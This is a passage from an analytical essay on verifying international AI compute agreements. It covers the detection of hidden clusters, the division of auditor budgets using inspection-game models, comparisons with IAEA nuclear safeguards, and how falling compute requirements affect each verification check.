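### People who know

Every hidden site has staff, suppliers and neighbours who could report it. If 200 people know about a site and each has a 1% chance in a year of telling an inspector, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18%. Informants, like the other methods, therefore work better against large sites, and hiding a site gets easier as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which employees who all fear the same police force do not.

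Prosecutors and reporters have used such information to uncover a good deal of chip smuggling, including more than 70 dealers in one investigation. But Epoch AI points out that dealers are partly visible because they need customers. Someone who keeps the chips to train a model in secret doesn't need to advertise, so the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumes for smuggling may be too high for hidden clusters. That rate also includes cases discovered after the chips had moved. Investigations can take longer than a training run, so an auditor who learns of a site a year late may find the cluster only after the model has been trained.

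An informant, such as a technician, can explain what a site is for, which a machine cannot. Five of the eight proposals include whistleblower protection, and four include interviews or human intelligence. Two also include monitoring where AI researchers work. If a dozen well-known specialists left their jobs for employers that publish nothing, that would be a reason to ask questions. Such monitoring also intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, which may explain why most of the proposals leave it out. Whistleblower protection costs an auditor little by comparison. It requires a channel that employees trust, a reward or a new home for those who take risks, and a few people to check the tips.

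Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose satellites have a 50% chance of finding a certain site, power records 40% and informants 30%. If the three were independent, together they would have a 79% chance of finding it. But an operator who hides the site carefully will weaken all three at once. If concealment halved each chance, the combined chance would fall to 49%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the second calculation is the safer guide when the operator is a state.

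### Testing a suspected gap under the sea

Critics of verification can always name another place to hide a data centre, and an auditor cannot search them all. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines in detail whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice.

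Underwater sites like this would need 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft's best-known underwater experiment, which ended in 2020, drew 0.24 MW. A Chinese module near Shanghai, which is not fully submerged, was operating at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Teague and colleagues conclude that existing engineering could scale up power and cooling, but that maintenance is a severe obstacle.

Large training runs need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Many of those stops would need only a restart, but technicians also have to clean and reconnect cables by hand, which they could not do in a data center on the seabed. Only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than speed, and would accept high costs, could get around that.

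An undersea site would be far easier to detect during construction than once it was running. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables of the necessary size. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and satellites can monitor those yards. Once the site was running, satellites would probably not detect its heat. Underwater microphones would pick it up only from fairly close by, and its sound would be hard to distinguish from that of other machinery at sea. Later repairs would probably make the site detectable again.

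Teague and colleagues conclude that hiding chips on the seabed is possible but much harder than hiding them on land, where construction attracts less attention and technicians can reach the machines. Their figures are order-of-magnitude estimates based partly on companies' own claims, and nobody has tested the detection methods on a real site. Still, they narrow the problem to a short list of ships and yards that an auditor can watch cheaply. Most of the search should stay on land. Other suspected gaps would be worth studying in the same way before anyone assigns inspectors to them.

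### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten use subtraction to estimate a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They start with 4.5 million H100-equivalents that are unaccounted for and expect that more work would find owners for much of them, leaving something like a million. They would not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

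The bound is less certain than it appears. Epoch AI's sales estimates are uncertain, and a 5% error in the 20.2 million figure would amount to another million H100-equivalents. The calculation also assumes that chips with a named owner are where that owner says they are, but the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases concern chips whose first buyer was respectable. However, a million H100-equivalents without a known owner would be spread over many small firms, most of them innocent, so the largest hidden cluster is probably far smaller than the bound.

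The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, estimates that 1.5% of AI compute would remain hidden once an agreement was in force. In one of its scenarios, about 500,000 H100-equivalents are hidden out of a world total of 200 million, or 0.25%. The two figures are compatible if the hidden chips date from before the agreement, when the world total was about 33 million, and the total grew afterwards. Even a share this small could matter, because 500,000 H100s in one cluster would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days at full speed, or in one to two weeks at realistic speeds.

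No such agreement exists, so nobody can check these numbers, but we can compare them with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is 1.4% to 8% of the stock at the end of 2025. A hidden share of 1.5% is near the low end of what smugglers moved when nobody was tracking chips systematically. Factory tracking should reduce smuggling, and so should China's signature, because Chinese law currently does not forbid dealers to sell the smuggled chips. But a government that wanted a secret cluster could acquire chips more effectively than a network of dealers, and it could set chips aside before the agreement started. An estimate well below 1% needs an explanation of how inspectors would stop that.

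The starting date of an agreement matters a great deal, because the same share of a larger stock is more chips. If 1.5% of the world's chips stayed hidden at the start, that would be about 465,000 H100-equivalents for an agreement that began in mid-2026, and 3 million for one that began when the world had 200 million. After the start, if tracking worked, the hidden stock could only shrink, because an operator could not replace failed or outdated chips without taking new ones from the monitored supply. AI hardware generally lasts for several years, so a search that found nothing in its first year could still succeed later, but the violator would have the use of most of its chips in the meantime.

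## Splitting a fixed budget

An auditor has to divide its budget among checking declared runs, accounting for known chips and finding hidden ones. Designers of verification regimes disagree about which to fund first, partly because they have different violators in mind.

### What the proposals would pay for first

Existing law starts with the declared runs of leading developers. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 put their duties on the makers of the largest models, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore more dangerous. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) has a similar emphasis. It defines verification as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, and its first examples are the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied and the results of evaluations.

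This order suits an auditor who expects trouble mainly from companies working in the open. Baker and colleagues cite press reports of leading developers falling short of promises to invest in safety, suppressing whistleblowers and rushing products to market. Such companies are few and easy to find, and each audit concerns a model that millions of people may use. But the auditor learns nothing about anyone who doesn't declare their training runs.

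MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to register AI chips and gather them in a limited number of monitored sites, leaving only very small clusters outside. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how such a site could work. At first, inspectors would have continuous access to the chips. Cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work would supplement their visits. If the auditor could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and the auditor would check that they stayed off.

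Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically enough for the monitored sites, because someone could always cut the power to a whole building. But the cost would be high for a company that had to move its chips or switch them off.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), also called Plan A, recommends, rather than predicts, that the United States and China gather chips jointly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, the two governments would take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into "whitesites", data centres that each side's auditors could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare. Companies would keep training models at these sites, below a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time.

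Plan A relies partly on a deadline to deal with hidden chips. Its designers expect 1.5% of chips to stay hidden, and they calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors. The plan therefore aims to achieve its purpose within a decade or two. This saves money on searching, but it works only if a secret project would be that slow.

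Baker and colleagues would spread the money over six layers of verification:

| Layer | What the auditor uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs that the chips keep of their own work | Insecure chips may need replacing, and suppliers may be untrustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
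| Physical sensors | Meters, plus re-runs of declared work on trusted chips | Several of the necessary tests do not exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Accomplices may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

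Each complete layer would include a method for each of Baker and colleagues' four checks, so it could verify compliance alone if the other layers failed. The three layers that rely on people could start soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress.

If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were independent, they would catch it 95% of the time. As with searches for hidden sites, though, one precaution by the violator can weaken several methods at once. Confining a secret to a small, loyal team weakens whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence, and a flaw in the trusted clusters that analyse the data could disable both network taps and sensors. If the six layers behaved like three independent ones, the detection rate would fall to 78%.

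### What eight proposals emphasise

Koopmanschap and Barten grouped the measures in eight proposals, including MIRI's draft treaty and the six layers, by the problem each measure addresses. They did not review Plan A, which appeared later. Adding up the entries in their tables gives this picture:

| Problem | Types of measure | Times a proposal includes one |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules | 15 | 56 |
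| Keeping new chips from going missing | 11 | 34 |
| Finding hidden chips | 8 | 30 |

Almost half of the entries concern chips that an auditor already controls. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Two of the proposals, Aguirre's essay and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, include no measure for finding hidden chips.

These are counts of ideas, which vary greatly in cost. Re-running training segments needs a small cluster and some specialists, while a single entry for human intelligence could represent thousands of staff. A proposal that mentions satellites once could still allocate most of its budget to them.

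Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification depends on finding hidden chips, since an auditor who cannot find them sees only what operators choose to show. They also expect this to become unmanageable before the other two problems do, as dangerous models need less compute. But they warn against concentrating research on it, because progress may be easier on the other two.

### Inspection games

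Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game and have studied it since the 1960s, when the problem came up in arms control. Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors each night. The first door leads to a prize worth 100 and the second to one worth 50. If the guard always watches the first door, a thief takes the 50 every time.

If the guard instead chooses a door at random each night, with a two-in-three chance of choosing the first, the thief has a one-in-three chance of taking 100 from the first door or a two-in-three chance of taking 50 from the second. Both are worth 33 on average, so the thief gains nothing by preferring one door. Any other odds would make one door more profitable. The guard can announce the odds, as long as nobody else knows which door he will guard that night.

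Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derive the same kind of rule for people who make false claims for benefits or credit. If a claim pays v and the penalty for a false one is f, the agency should audit it with probability (v − u) / f to hold a liar's expected gain to u. Suppose a $1,000 claim carries a $5,000 penalty and a $2,000 claim a $10,000 penalty. To hold the expected gain from lying to $500, the agency should audit 10% of the smaller claims and 15% of the larger ones. Auditing 20% of both would reduce the expected gain to zero.

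Das and colleagues point out that penalties can be this large, since China's export-control authority fines companies five to ten times the value of an illegal sale. They also prove that a higher penalty never leaves the agency worse off. However, they assume that an audit always exposes a false claim. That is reasonable for a bank balance, but a search of a country can miss a hidden data centre.

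In their best solutions, the agency audits one false claim very slightly less than the rule requires. Everyone who lies then makes that claim, so the agency can choose the claim that harms it least. An AI auditor could similarly watch known data centres a little less than hidden sites, so that anyone who cheats does so where inspectors already have the address and can stop a run sooner.

### A budget of 100

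An invented example shows how an auditor could divide its effort. Suppose it has 100 units, which could be inspectors or millions of dollars, and a violator can choose among three routes:

- **A false declaration**, which presents a forbidden run as a permitted one.
- **An undeclared run on known chips**, in a data centre that the auditor already monitors.
- **A run on hidden chips**, at a site the auditor has not found.

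If the auditor spends x units on a route, the chance that a violation there goes undetected is e^(−x/c), where c measures how hard the route is to watch. The constant is 5 for false declarations, 20 for undeclared runs on known chips and 60 for runs on hidden chips. These values are made up, but their order reflects how little effort spot checks take and how hard it is to search a country. Halving the chance of missing a violation therefore takes about 3.5, 14 and 42 units respectively.

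A successful run is worth 1 to the violator on the first two routes but only 0.3 on hidden chips, because a secret cluster is expensive, slow to build and probably small. The violator multiplies each route's value by the chance of going undetected and picks the route with the highest result.

The auditor wants that highest result to be as low as possible. As long as one route offers more than the others, moving effort to it from them will lower the result, so the best division makes all three equal. If u is their common value, the auditor must spend 5 × ln(1/u) on declarations, 20 × ln(1/u) on known chips and 60 × ln(0.3/u) on hidden chips. These add up to 100 when u is 0.13, which gives:

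- about 10 units for declared runs, with an 87% chance of detection
- about 41 for known chips, also with an 87% chance
- about 49 for hidden chips, with a 56% chance

The hidden route receives the most effort and still has the lowest detection rate. The auditor can accept that because a hidden run is worth less to the violator.

The best split depends on the size of the budget. Below about 30 units, the auditor should spend nothing on hidden chips, because the other two routes still offer the violator more than 0.3. Four-fifths of the budget should go to known chips and the rest to declarations. Above 30 units, about 71% of each extra unit should go to hidden chips, 24% to known chips and 6% to declarations. This may be one reason for a small national regulator and a well-funded international inspectorate to choose different priorities.

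The next table compares this division with four others. The middle columns give the violator's expected gain on each route, and the last column the route a violator would choose:

| Declared / known / hidden | False declaration | Known chips | Hidden chips | Violator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 41 / 49 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | Any |
| 15 / 40 / 45 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 | Hidden chips |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.17 | Known chips |
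| 80 / 15 / 5 | Almost 0 | 0.47 | 0.28 | Known chips |
| 5 / 15 / 80 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.08 | Known chips |

An equal split is fairly good, giving the same protection as 69 units divided in the best way. An auditor who starts with declared runs and adds a little of everything else might end up with the 80/15/5 split, which protects no better than 19 units divided in the best way. Overcorrecting by putting 80 units into hidden chips would be just as bad, because known chips would still get only 15. The 15/40/45 split is almost as good as the best one, so the auditor needs only a rough idea of the right division.

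### Changing the assumptions

The auditor will not know how hard each route is to watch or how much it is worth. The following table changes one assumption at a time. Its last column shows what the violator could gain if the auditor did not notice the change and kept to the 10/41/49 division:

| Changed assumption | Best division | Violator's gain | Gain if the auditor keeps 10 / 41 / 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
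| None | 10 / 41 / 49 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A hidden run is worth 1 | 6 / 24 / 71 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| A hidden run is worth 0.1 | 14 / 56 / 30 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Hidden chips are twice as hard to find (c = 120) | 8 / 34 / 58 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Known chips are twice as hard to monitor (c = 40) | 8 / 66 / 26 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| No search finds more than half of hidden clusters | 8 / 32 / 60 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Misjudging how hard it is to find hidden chips weakens the audit only slightly. Overestimating how well known chips are monitored weakens it much more, and that mistake is easy to make while workload detectors have been tested only in simulations and on single chips. Underestimating the value of a hidden run also weakens the audit substantially.

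The value of a hidden run depends partly on the rules of the agreement. In the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a reader worried that a secret project might have enough computing power to build a superintelligence. The reply was that methods spread to secret projects but chips do not, so Plan A would hold back new methods and let the monitored sites improve mostly by adding chips. A secret project would then have few new discoveries to copy. The reader then asked what would stop it from rediscovering the banned methods on its own. If nothing did, a hidden run would be more valuable than the reply suggests. The value of a hidden cluster is also very uncertain because the AI Futures Project's estimate, quoted in the same discussion, is that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute.

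If no search can find more than half of hidden clusters, extra money soon helps little. Doubling the budget to 200 units would cut the violator's gain only from 0.20 to 0.16, compared with a fall from 0.13 to 0.04 under the original assumptions. The formula e^(−x/c) treats each unit of effort as another independent chance of discovery, but searches are not independent if they all depend on seeing the same building or on the same few people talking.

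The example also supports the warning about research. If research made the monitoring of known chips twice as effective, cutting their c from 20 to 10, the violator's gain would fall from 0.13 to 0.10. To reduce the gain as much by improving the search for hidden chips, research would have to cut their c from 60 to 39, about a third. If that is much less likely than doubling the effectiveness of meters and records, research money should go to meters and records, even though nearly half of the inspectors should be looking for hidden chips.

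The game assumes that every violator plans carefully, but careless companies commit violations in their declared runs whatever the auditor does elsewhere. If half of all violators were careless, and their violations were equally harmful, a 23/37/40 split would minimise the average harm. If nine in ten were careless, the best split would be 34/35/32, which is close to equal. Carelessness is therefore a good reason to spend more on declared runs than the game suggests, but it would not justify spending 80% on them unless deliberate violators were extremely rare.

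### How nuclear inspectors moved their effort

The IAEA mostly inspected declared activity in its first decades. Under the agreements it used in the 1970s and 1980s, a state without nuclear weapons declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked that none had gone missing. States that declared more material received more inspections, so much of the effort went to countries with large civil nuclear industries, such as Canada, Japan and West Germany.

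Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they discovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, including an undeclared plant at Tarmiya that separated uranium with giant electromagnets. Iraq had also done secret work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the routine inspections did not cover. An audit of declared activity misses both hidden sites and undeclared work at known sites, and Iraq had used both.

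Closer checks on declared sites can expose hidden activity, as they did in North Korea. In 1992, inspectors took samples at its declared plant for separating plutonium, and analysis showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

The IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, and more than 140 states now have one in force. A state that adopts it has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its production of centrifuge parts and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

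The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) freed some of the resources to search for undeclared nuclear activity by checking declared material less often. It can reduce routine inspections in a state where, under the Additional Protocol, it has found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. For example, it then aims to detect a diversion of spent reactor fuel within a year instead of three months. It still inspects declared material, because a state that could take fuel from a reactor unnoticed would not need to build a secret plant.

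Today the agency plans its work for each state with a method called acquisition path analysis. Analysts list every technically plausible way the state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, building a secret plant or importing the material. They estimate how long each step would take given the state's existing industry, and choose inspections that cover all the paths, with more effort on the quicker ones. For a state with reactors but no plant for separating plutonium, inspectors would count the fuel and look for signs that the state was building such a plant.

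Baker and colleagues started from an IAEA framework in developing their four checks. Under a path analysis for AI, the split of audit effort would vary by country. In a country that hosts large data centres but makes no chips, the quickest way to break a rule would probably be an undeclared run on known chips, so most of the effort would go to accounting. In a country with its own chip factories, the auditor would also need people at the factories, because the government could set chips aside before anyone registered them.

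But unequal budgets cause political trouble. Russia and several other states objected when the IAEA extended its state-by-state planning, partly because they feared the agency would treat states differently for political reasons. An AI auditor that relied on a formula would face the same complaint from any government whose score led to more inspections, although published criteria would make the complaint easier to answer.

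### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The IAEA has for decades counted eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. But the compute needed for a dangerous AI model falls as training methods improve, so an AI auditor would have to repeat its path analysis much more often. A country that lacked enough chips for any forbidden run one year might have enough two years later without buying more.

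Nuclear work also leaves better evidence than AI training does. Particles of enriched uranium can stay on a wall for years, and inspectors can collect them with a cloth. A chip without logging firmware keeps no such trace of the model it trained. An AI auditor who arrives after the work has ended will therefore usually find less than a nuclear inspector would, and needs to spend more on continuous monitoring.

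The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states and requires inspections only of the others. An AI agreement would have to start with the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers and are more used to inspecting others than being inspected. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA reports violators to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, rather than punishing them itself. The United States and China both have a veto there, so either could block action against itself.

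Nuclear inspectors had time to learn from their failure in Iraq. Six years passed between the discovery of Iraq's programme and the approval of the Additional Protocol, and Iraq had not yet built a bomb when the war ended the programme. An AI training run can finish in a few months, so an auditor could not safely wait for its first big failure before acting. That is a reason to fund some searching for undeclared runs from the start, even if other work looks more productive.

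### Trust and political will

Critics object that dividing the budget well cannot save an agreement that governments do not want to keep. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START treaties and their successor limited American and Russian weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran failed even though verification worked. The United States left after barely two years, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits.

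Plan A would require each government to trust the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the estimate of how many chips remain hidden, though its supporters claim that it needs no trust. They argue that each side would benefit even if it assumed that the other would cheat as much as possible. Astral Codex Ten itself ranks the collapse of the deal above hidden chips among the dangers of moving too slowly.

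*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, argues that the plan contains only half of a deal because it details how governments would see all computing but gives no procedure for making decisions. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement says the plan seems to assume political leaders will accept its view of superintelligence by 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly do not specify who would run the controls or what would happen after an auditor found a violation.

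That last question affects the budget directly. In the example, discovery stops the forbidden run but costs the violator nothing else, so cheating is always worth trying. With a penalty, a violator has something to lose:

| Penalty for a violator who is caught, compared with a successful run worth 1 | Effort needed to make every route unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33 units |
| 0.2 | 100 units |
| 0.1 | 143 units |

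A government that would lose little by being caught, or that badly wants the model, needs far more watching than a company that faces prosecution. If allies would excuse a violation, the auditor must spend much more to achieve the same deterrence. Willingness to punish violations therefore matters at least as much as how the budget is divided.

The best reply is that verification can help create political will. Baker and colleagues observe that American and Chinese lawmakers have backed away from stricter rules because each side fears falling behind the other. That fear would be weaker if each could check that the other was holding back. They add that severe threats have made rivals cooperate quickly before, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that research and policy work now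 can make future agreements more likely by lowering their cost and easing security concerns, although some activities, such as using AI in weapons, will remain politically very hard to verify.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Joint trials would be a sensible use of a small budget. The two governments could test a meter or a trusted cluster on a data centre that neither considers sensitive, and learn how well it works before either has to rely on it.

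The reply is more convincing about why governments would sign an agreement than about why they would stay in it. Inspections give governments early and reliable evidence of a violation, but they also produce false alarms and disputes over access, which a hostile government can use as reasons to leave. An auditor can reduce that danger by paying for careful follow-up of alarms and good protection of secrets. Neither would raise the detection rate much in the example above, but without them an agreement might not last long enough for the detection rate to matter.

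## When to move effort from one place to another

A division of effort that suits the first year of an agreement will probably be wrong by the third. Training methods improve, so a run that once needed a large declared cluster can later fit into a building nobody watches. Developers also get a growing share of their models' ability from work that a limit on a single run does not cover. An auditor should therefore decide beforehand how often to review the split and what evidence would justify changing it.

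### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers agree that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year, probably several-fold, but their estimates differ widely.

The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress is about 3× a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper starts from a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of weights and the amount of training data. It assumes that better methods have the same effect as multiplying the weights and data by a constant factor each year, and fits that factor to models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the same rate to project a 27-fold improvement by the end of 2026.

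Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6×. They combined 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into a single scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. Models of different sizes within one family share the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth as much as multiplying the compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The three generations disagreed a good deal, and the full range runs from 1×, meaning no progress, to 50×.

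The highest estimates are for catch-up, which means matching a level of ability that another developer has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each score on an index of benchmarks, it fits a line to the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

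The individual lines show the training compute needed for a given score falling by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two unusually expensive models had driven the result, but removing them only lowered the average to 44× and left the median at 16×. Other objections are harder to answer. Developers may train newer models to do well on the benchmarks, and the training total leaves out the computing that reasoning models do while they answer. The post's overall estimate is 20×, with a range of 2× to 200×. Even one of the critics forecast that the compute needed for a certain score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026.

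Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10× a year for algorithmic progress, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. It attributes much of the gain to better data. One source of such data is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

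The right estimate depends on the purpose of the rule. If governments want to stop a dangerous ability from spreading, the catch-up rate is relevant, because a violator may be able to learn from a model that already has it. If they want to stop anyone from reaching an ability that no model has yet, the slower estimates fit better, because there is no stronger model to learn from.

Small clusters may also gain less than average from algorithmic improvements. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If later improvements also work best at large scale, an auditor could lower the threshold for small hidden runs more slowly. But these experiments were billions of times smaller than a run of 10^26 FLOP, so relying on them would be risky.

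### What a falling threshold does to each check

Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and the auditor lowers the threshold every year to keep covering it. The table uses Shavit's sampling formula for a 90% chance of detection, and assumes that the world's stock of chips does not grow:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Threshold after one year | Chip inspectors after one year (15 today) | Threshold after three years | H100s that could then do the run in a year |
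|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 46 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 117 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 92 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 |
| 10× | 10^25 | 154 | 10^23 | 3 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^24 | 250 | 2.4 × 10^22 | Less than 1 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 920 | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than 1 |

The last row is hard to believe. It implies that in three years one H100 could do in five days what takes 10^26 FLOP now. Rates that high probably last only a short time after a new ability appears, while efficiency gains are easy to find.

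Even at the slowest rate, 3× a year, the auditor needs 27 times as many inspections after three years, or about 420 inspectors instead of 15. With only 15, its chance of catching the run would fall from 90% to 8%. If the stock of chips also kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the auditor would need about 7,300 inspectors.

Together, the two trends multiply the number of inspections needed by almost eight each year. If an auditor set its staffing levels once a year, its probability of detection would drop from 90% to 26% before the next review. With quarterly reviews, it would drop only to 75%. No inspectorate can grow eightfold every year, so the auditor would have to shift from visits to instruments and records that cover many chips at once.

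Compute accounting becomes stricter too. In the earlier example of a site with 100,000 H100s, the auditor could leave up to 2,100 chips unexplained and still rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP. If that allowance shrinks by a factor of three each year, it falls to 700 chips after one year and about 80 after three. A register that passes this year could therefore fail next year even if the operator changes nothing.

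Audits of declared runs grow more slowly, so their share of the budget should usually shrink as the threshold falls.

Hidden chips are the hardest case. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a method stops working the "enforcement breaking point." Satellites reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s but may miss sites of 1,000. A run that needs the larger site today would fit into the smaller one after about two years if the number of chips it needs falls 3× a year, 15 months at 6×, or 10 months at 16×. The auditor should increase its search while dangerous runs still need large sites. Later it should move money from satellites to trade records, informants and tracking new chips from the factory, which do not depend on how a building looks. This shift will work only if the tracking has started by then.

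### Ability that comes from outside the main training run

Some improvements in models are not reflected in the size of any one run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI could get a better model from a smaller final run. Until recently, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement-learning techniques made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques cut the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold. In its illustration, a developer could replace $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

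For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the same change would leave a total of about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a run threshold covered a smaller part of its work even as the total grew. An auditor who sees this pattern should put less effort into re-running segments of the final run and more into accounting for the company's research chips.

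Developers may return to larger training runs, however. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, and it reasons that at that pace post-training would soon make up a large part of the total. It therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If developers return to larger runs, run thresholds will become more informative again, and an auditor that has dismissed its specialists will have to find new ones.

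Growth in reinforcement learning also makes power meters and advance registration of training data less useful, so auditors would have to shift effort to the operator's logs and to evaluators inside the company.

Inference raises a separate problem, because a developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) points out that the consequences depend on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or as part of training. He expects rapid growth in inference for customers to "derail" governance based on training thresholds, reduce the need for power-hungry data centres, and make published model weights matter less. Weights would probably matter less because they are of limited use to someone without enough chips to run the model at length. In a revised version from October 2025, *Inference Scaling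 and AI Governance*, Ord is more cautious and says the weights would matter "somewhat" less.

Ord's argument weakens the case for counting training FLOP more than the case for counting chips. If ability depends on how much compute a model uses while it answers, an auditor still wants to know who has many chips. But listing 35,000 chips as "inference" would no longer be enough to exclude them from further checks. The auditor would also have to ask whether the chips serve millions of customers or run a few copies of a model on one problem for weeks.

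Distillation also makes a model more capable than its declared compute would suggest. IFP reports that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, which saves them much of the expensive reinforcement learning, and it cites an industry estimate that stopping this would add about seven months to the American lead. An auditor who looks only at the Chinese company's run sees a small, permitted amount of compute. The American company can address part of the problem outside the audit by limiting who collects its model's answers in bulk.

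Developers can also spread training over several sites, which weakens any registration rule based on the size of a single cluster. *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that GPT-4.5 was trained this way.

### Signs that effort is in the wrong place

The number of violations found is a poor guide to where effort should move, because inspectors find violations where they look. Suppose 80 inspectors of declared runs find ten violations in a year and five inspectors of hidden sites find two. The total is higher for declared runs, but the inspectors of hidden sites found more than three times as many violations per person. An auditor can reduce this bias by choosing a small part of its checks at random, including some in places it considers safe.

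When chip-hours do not add up, the right response depends on where the gap is. If chip-hours at known data centres are unexplained, the auditor should move people from declared runs to accounting at those sites, starting with chips listed as idle or broken. If the registers balance but factories have delivered more chips than the registers list, more accounting will not help, and the auditor should spend the money on tracing shipments and searching for hidden sites.

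A model may be stronger than its declared compute explains. To check, an auditor can use the formula from Ho and colleagues to calculate the ability expected from the declared run and compare it with the model's test results. A capability score 0.39 higher than expected corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute.

This comparison can easily raise a false alarm, as it would for GPT-5. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 in its strongest setting, and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. Half a year of average progress accounts for about 0.15 of the 0.56 difference. A developer would normally need more than ten times as much compute to get the rest, but GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Better post-training explains the result without any false report. The auditor should first ask the developer about post-training, distillation and data, and move inspectors to its clusters only if the answers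 don't account for the gap.

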